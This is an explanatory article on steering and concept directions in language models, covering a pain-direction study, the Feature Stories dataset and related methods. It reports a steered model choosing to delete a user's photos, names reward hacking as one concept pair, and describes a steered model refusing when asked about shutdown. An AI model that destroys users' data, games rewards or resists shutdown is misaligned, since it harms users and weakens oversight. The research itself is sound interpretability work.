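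Tagliabue and colleagues used steering to test whether models use the pain direction. They finetuned three Qwen models to stop them from automatically denying feelings, then had them choose between two buttons. With the pain direction added, the 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete the user's photos rather than turn on a lamp 83% of the time. It did so 10% of the time with a sadness direction, 8% with random directions and never without steering. The pain direction clearly affects the model's choices, and disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the effect.

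But the steered model's choices didn't look like attempts to stop the pain. It chose a button that "relieves your pain" over a switch that did nothing 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse. The choices also depended on a narrow range of steering strengths, and most of them barely changed at half the strength.

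The pain direction may have little effect unless someone adds it artificially. Mistreatment by users raises the pain score, but in 140 conversations with such mistreatment, the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 choices. The researchers also removed the pain directions from all 25 models, and 24 responded to mistreatment much as before. They caution that the models had shown little distress before the removal, so there may have been no visible effect to remove.

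## 1,036 pairs of opposites: how much text a stable definition needs

Anthropic's emotion vectors came from 1,200 stories per emotion, and the pain direction came from 200 sentences. Such samples are large enough if the direction would change little with a new batch of texts. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured this change for 1,036 concepts, each with a named opposite.

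They chose concepts that matter for AI safety, from compassion and cruelty to correct and faulty code. For each pair, they wrote only a one- or two-sentence description, with some help from language models. The description for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the reward system to get credit. The rest is automatic:

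1. A generator model takes one pair, one language and one genre, and invents ten situations.
2. For each situation, it writes two stories with the same characters, one for each side of the pair.
3. It repeats this in five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, including diaries, memos and fables. A second generator model then does the same.
4. The subject model reads the stories. The researchers average its activations over each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens, and compute the difference in means between the two sides.

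This gives 1,000 stories per side and costs about $0.48 per pair. The full data set, Feature Stories, has 2,072,000 stories. The subject models were versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

### Calm as opposed to what

Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a concept alone doesn't determine a direction, so they define each direction by a pair of opposites. Their example is calm. The emotion study subtracted the average over all emotions, and most emotions on such a list are unpleasant. A direction for calm would then mostly run from unpleasant to pleasant, and it would change whenever the list changed.

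Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for intensity. Calm is at (1, −1), anxiety and anger are at (−1, 1), and sadness and boredom are at (−1, −1). The other four emotions average (−1, 0), and subtracting that average from calm gives a direction of (2, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with pure pleasantness. If we add joy and excitement at (1, 1), the direction for calm becomes (1.33, −1.33), a turn of 18 degrees, although calm is still at (1, −1).

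"Calm" could mean different things, depending on which opposite is named. If the opposite is anxiety, the direction is (2, −2), whatever else is on the list. If it is excitement, the direction is (0, −2), which has no pleasantness component.

Writing both stories from one situation also removes some differences unrelated to the concept. In the emotion study, the rent cheque had bounced for the desperate character but not for the happy one. Here, both characters start in the same circumstances, although the generator can still make those circumstances diverge as the story goes on.

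However, naming an opposite doesn't remove pleasantness. Even (2, −2) has a cosine of 0.71 with pleasantness. Most of the real pairs also contrast something good with something bad. The largest component that the 1,036 directions share runs roughly from betrayal and exploitation to trust and collaboration, and accounts for 23–25% of their total squared length. When the researchers pushed a Llama model away from fear and towards calm, its answer about the future began "I'm excited to share", which is more cheerful than calm.

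### Sorting stories and finding the same direction twice

To measure stability, Scherbakov and colleagues computed two directions for the same pair from separate samples of stories and took the cosine between them. They also checked how well a direction sorted stories that weren't used to compute it. The table shows the range across the three model families, using the median pair in each.

| Stories per side | How they drew the stories | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two directions |
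|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Each side separately | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | Each side separately | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | In matched pairs | – | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | In matched pairs | – | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per side, a direction sorts new stories fairly well, even though a second sample gives a very different direction. This is possible because each noisy direction is closer to the ideal direction, the one that unlimited stories would give, than to the other noisy direction. If two noisy directions have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.66, the square root of 0.43, with the ideal direction. If the two sides lie three standard deviations apart along the ideal direction and the stories scatter equally in all directions, the sides are still about two standard deviations apart along a noisy direction. The AUROC is then 0.92 instead of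 0.98.

A simple noise model fits all four rows of the table. Each computed direction is the true difference v plus noise, and the noise has an average squared length of s²/N, where N is the number of stories per side. This is the 1/N rule that Wenkmann and Garreau proved for concept activation vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise in two separate samples is nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two directions is about

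N / (N + k), where k = s² / ‖v‖²

A cosine of 0.43 at 8 stories implies a k of about 10.6, which predicts a cosine of 0.92 at 128 stories, the value the researchers found. The same k predicts 0.98 at 500 stories, below the reported 0.994, but the 500-story samples kept each story together with its partner. For these matched samples, a k of about 2.8 fits both rows.

Sampling in matched pairs reduces the noise about as much as collecting four times as many stories would. When a sample contains both stories about a situation, the characters and setting affect both averages and largely cancel out.

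Other estimates of how many examples are enough can mislead if they measure something else. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 pictures per concept, based on how accurately the directions classify pictures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested stability for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model. For most of them, the direction from 100 pairs of answers had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference direction from 500 pairs. But the reference included those 100 pairs and was less noisy. Under the same noise model, a cosine of 0.9 on this test corresponds to only about 0.76 between directions from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

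A few dozen stories may give a direction stable enough for a rough detector, but they aren't enough for comparing concepts, because two directions each built from eight stories, with a cosine of 0.4 between them, could represent two related concepts or the same concept twice.

### Truthfulness is harder than leadership

Some pairs need many more stories than others. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, egoism versus altruism, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization were among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models. At least six of the seven classical moral dilemmas were in the slowest third, while all five pairs about leadership styles were in the fastest third. The ranking was similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96.

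The words in the stories are enough to predict much of this ranking without the subject models. Scherbakov and colleagues compared how often each word appeared on the two sides of a pair. The more similar these word frequencies were, the more slowly the direction converged, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This measure alone separated the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

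The explanation may be harmless. Stories about lying and truthfulness can contain the same promises, questions and answers, so their average activations differ little and k is large. But much of the direction could also reflect differences in vocabulary, with directions converging quickly when the two sides use different words.

The researchers tested how well weighted counts of words and word pairs could separate the opposites in the English stories. The median AUROC was 0.986, about the same as for directions from 128 stories. For example, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. Word counts did worse on truthfulness versus lying (0.834) and egoism versus altruism (0.719). For most pairs, then, near-perfect sorting of new stories is no evidence that a direction captures more than vocabulary.

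They then replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with nouns such as "thing" and "place", and recomputed the directions for ten pairs. Eight of the new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The lowest cosine was 0.78, for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above.

This shows that the directions don't depend on a handful of words. Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that the directions capture the underlying concept, but the masked stories still contain all their less distinctive words. Repeating the word-count test on the masked stories would show how well those words alone identify the concept. The averaged word vectors from the pain study would be an even harder test.

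Two other results suggest that the directions capture more than the exact words in the stories. In the Qwen model, the direction for familial duty promotes Korean and Japanese words for "together", although none of the stories are in those languages. In the middle layers, a token's score depends much more on the words before it than on the word itself. Scores at punctuation marks separate the two sides best, which fits the earlier finding that the closing full stop of a statement is a good place to read whether the statement is true. But these scores could still be a running total of the vocabulary so far.

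### A new generator changes the direction most

Scherbakov and colleagues also computed a direction after leaving out all the stories from one language, genre or generator. They tested it on the omitted stories and compared it with a direction computed from only those stories.

| Omitted stories | AUROC on them | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
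| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One generator | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

The direction changes with little effect on the AUROC. Each generator wrote 500 stories per side, and the directions from two mixed samples of that size have a cosine above 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain a cosine of 0.87 between generators. If each direction consists of a common part and a part specific to its generator, the specific part makes up about 13% of the squared length.

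The figure of 0.99 therefore shows only that repeating the procedure gives the same direction. Both halves contain stories by both generators, so any patterns peculiar to those two models affect both directions. Writing more stories with the same generators would make the direction more stable but wouldn't remove those patterns, while adding a third generator would weaken their effect.

Even 0.87 is probably higher than two research teams working independently would get, because both generators received the same descriptions, instructions and sample stories. In the study of six moral foundations, generated sentences and published vignettes gave much less similar directions, though the vignette directions were very noisy.

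The prompt format matters less for most concepts. The researchers presented each story in five ways, including on its own, as a user's message, and as the model's own answer. The mean cosine between directions from different formats was 0.90 to 0.98. Directions for how someone reasons or writes, such as working backwards from a goal, verbosity, and stating assumptions, shifted the most. Directions for comforting versus tormenting and violence versus safety shifted the least.

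Most of the shift between formats was common to many concepts. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of it, compared with under 1% if the shifts had been random. Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that the format changes the register of the text, which would affect concepts like verbosity most. The concepts that shift most with format are not the ones that need the most stories, so someone defining a direction for careful reasoning needs to test several formats even if the direction converges after a few stories.

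### Warmth and empathy

With this many concepts, some directions nearly coincide. In the Qwen model, the direction for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy against indifference and 0.850 with care against harm. The median for all other concepts was 0.163. To check that such neighbours aren't duplicates, the researchers compared the gap between each concept and its nearest neighbour with the noise in the concept's own direction. The gap was at least 2.4 times the noise for every concept in all three models.

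So the stories for warmth and empathy reliably give different directions. But the test accounts only for sampling noise, and changing the generator typically turns a direction by more than the angle between warmth and empathy. We can't tell from this test whether one generator's warmth direction would be closer to a second generator's warmth direction or to the second generator's empathy direction.

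*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, shows why it can matter to compare a concept's direction with those of other concepts too. It computed emotion directions from recordings of five speakers and compared them with directions from five others. The two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, but anger also had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. For happiness, the corresponding figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Only sadness was much closer to itself than to any other emotion. The emotions with small margins were also the ones that didn't steer the speech toward the intended emotion.

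The Feature Stories directions also overlap as a group. Six shared components account for about two thirds of a typical direction's squared length. If warmth, empathy, care and trust all score high on a text, the scores may all come from the same component, so they are much weaker evidence than high scores from four independent detectors.

### Verified examples in real text

To test the directions outside generated stories, Scherbakov and colleagues took 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 texts with the most extreme token scores. In each text, they marked the five tokens with the strongest scores, along with a few neighbours. They then gave a judge model the pair's description and used it to check whether the marked words clearly expressed the intended side.

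Every pair had at least one verified example in every model. At least 920 of the 1,036 pairs had 64 or more verified examples in one of the two collections. Contrasts of style, such as formal versus casual, had the most examples, and specialised ones, such as safe memory access versus memory errors, had the fewest.

These figures measure coverage, meaning whether a search can find any real examples of each concept. They don't give an error rate, because nobody checked the other 99.9% of the texts. If 5,000 conversations expressed a concept and 64 of the top 128 results were correct, we wouldn't know where the other 4,936 ranked. We also wouldn't know how many texts without the concept a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch most of the 5,000.

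Coverage is also easy to achieve by chance. Each pair has about 512 candidate texts across both sides and both collections, so even if just 1% passed by chance, the probability of finding at least one would be 99.4%. The actual pass rate of 49–54% is far more informative than coverage, but chance can raise it too, because a text passes if any one of its marked passages does. If each of five passages had a 10% chance of passing, 41% of the texts would pass. Running the same search with random directions would show how much of the pass rate comes from the concept.

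### Steering answers on the concept's own theme

For the steering test, a language model wrote 24 prompts for each of 1,035 pairs, all about the pair's theme but favouring neither side. The researchers added or subtracted the direction, and a judge model rated the answers from 0 to 2 using the AxBench formula. At the best layer and strength, the average ratings were 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma.

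These scores are much higher than the 0.24 that difference-in-means directions got in AxBench, but the tasks aren't comparable. The instructions in AxBench were unrelated to the concept, whereas here even an unsteered answer can express it. For example, one prompt is about whether people can change their economic circumstances, and the unsteered Llama answer attributes such change to hard work and determination. Steering towards "hardiness" gives almost the same answer, while steering towards "helplessness" gives a completely different one.

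Scherbakov and colleagues therefore also compared steered answers with unsteered ones and found that steering improved the scores in both directions. But the strongest setting often damaged the text. When they steered Qwen towards the opposite side of a pair, 47% of its answers became repetitive, compared with 19% for Llama and 2% for Gemma. One Qwen model, steered towards resistance, was asked whether it would mind being shut down. It refused and then wrote a long list of sentences beginning "I do not have any".

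Steering expressed the concept most strongly about halfway through each model, at layer 19 of 36 in Qwen, 14 of 32 in Llama and 22 of 42 in Gemma. The researchers could predict these layers to within one by measuring where each model's own processing shrinks or strengthens the direction. Someone with a new model could use the same measurement to avoid a long search for the best layer.

They also used the directions to study longer tasks, where the results are more exploratory. When Qwen worked on difficult science and mathematics problems, its activations moved sharply towards confidence near the end of correct attempts but not incorrect ones. However, about half of the incorrect attempts (63 of 127) never finished, so they had no conclusion where confidence could rise.

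The researchers also repeated the Tylenol experiment with cough syrup and ibuprofen. Some directions rose with the dose of each drug but barely moved when the number was a count of steps walked. However, for each model, the researchers picked the two directions out of 1,036 that showed this pattern most strongly, so the curves are clear partly because of that selection.

### A distribution in place of one direction

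If different samples give different directions, a concept can be represented by a distribution over directions instead of a single one. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a normal distribution, which they call a Gaussian concept subspace. They studied 16 concepts, such as birds, towns and motor races. For each one, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts. The researchers drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a linear classifier on them and recorded its direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. The distribution has the mean of those directions and a separate variance for each dimension.

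They then sampled new directions from within one standard deviation of the mean. The original directions had cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another, while the new ones had cosines above 0.93. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives more consistent directions, but it follows from staying close to the mean. Cutting a normal distribution off at one standard deviation leaves 29% of its variance. If the original directions have a cosine of 0.8, so that noise makes up 20% of their squared length, the new ones should have a cosine of

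0.8 / (0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93

The width of the distribution mostly measures how much the direction depends on which texts were sampled. They motivate the distribution by suggesting that a concept may have many facets, but with larger samples it would shrink towards a single point, even if the concept had several real facets. To capture facets such as grief over a death and grief over a divorce, one would need to compute a separate direction from texts about each.

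The steering test is also inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues tried to make a Llama 2 chat model write joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones. They steered with the average of the directions sampled within one, two, three, four or five standard deviations. An average of many sampled directions lies very close to the mean, so all five averages should be nearly identical. Yet at one steering strength, their joyfulness scores ranged from 1.68 to 2.98. This suggests that the test is noisy, and that the small difference between the distribution's best score of 2.98 and a single classifier's 3.02 means little. The difference in means did worse, with a best score of 1.80, unlike in most of the comparisons described earlier.

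### 40,000 words without opposites

PaCE, an earlier collection of concept directions by Luo and colleagues, covers far more concepts than Feature Stories. It has directions for 40,000 common words, but only about 30 texts for each and no named opposites. If its directions were as noisy as those in Feature Stories, two separate sets of 30 texts for the same word would give directions with a cosine of only about 0.74. The cosine could be higher for concrete words such as "laptop", because texts about them have a more distinctive vocabulary than texts for most of the pairs in Feature Stories.

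PaCE also uses its directions differently. Scherbakov and colleagues score a text on each direction separately, so overlapping concepts all rise together. Luo and colleagues instead try to explain an activation z as a sum of a few concept directions. If the columns of D are the directions and c lists how much of each to use, they minimise

½‖z − Dc‖² + α(τ‖c‖₁ + ½(1 − τ)‖c‖²)

There are many more directions than dimensions, so many different combinations could rebuild the same activation. The terms after the plus sign favour combinations that use few concepts, and α and τ set how strongly. A language model marks which concepts are undesirable for the task. The method then removes their share of the activation and leaves the rest, including any part the directions couldn't rebuild.

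Luo and colleagues argue that this also helps with ambiguous words. A direction for "kill" may mix violence with killing time, but the method can use "murder" for one sense and "spend" for the other. Their evidence for this is only indirect. The method gets better results on safety and language quality than methods that remove a single direction for "harmful".

In tests of the method's parts on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a small set of emotion concepts gave a safety score of 50.2%. Using 10,000 concepts raised the score to 57.6%, and further changes, including removing the 50 most undesirable concepts, raised it to 76.5%. The method took 45 seconds per response, compared with 12 seconds for the unmodified model.
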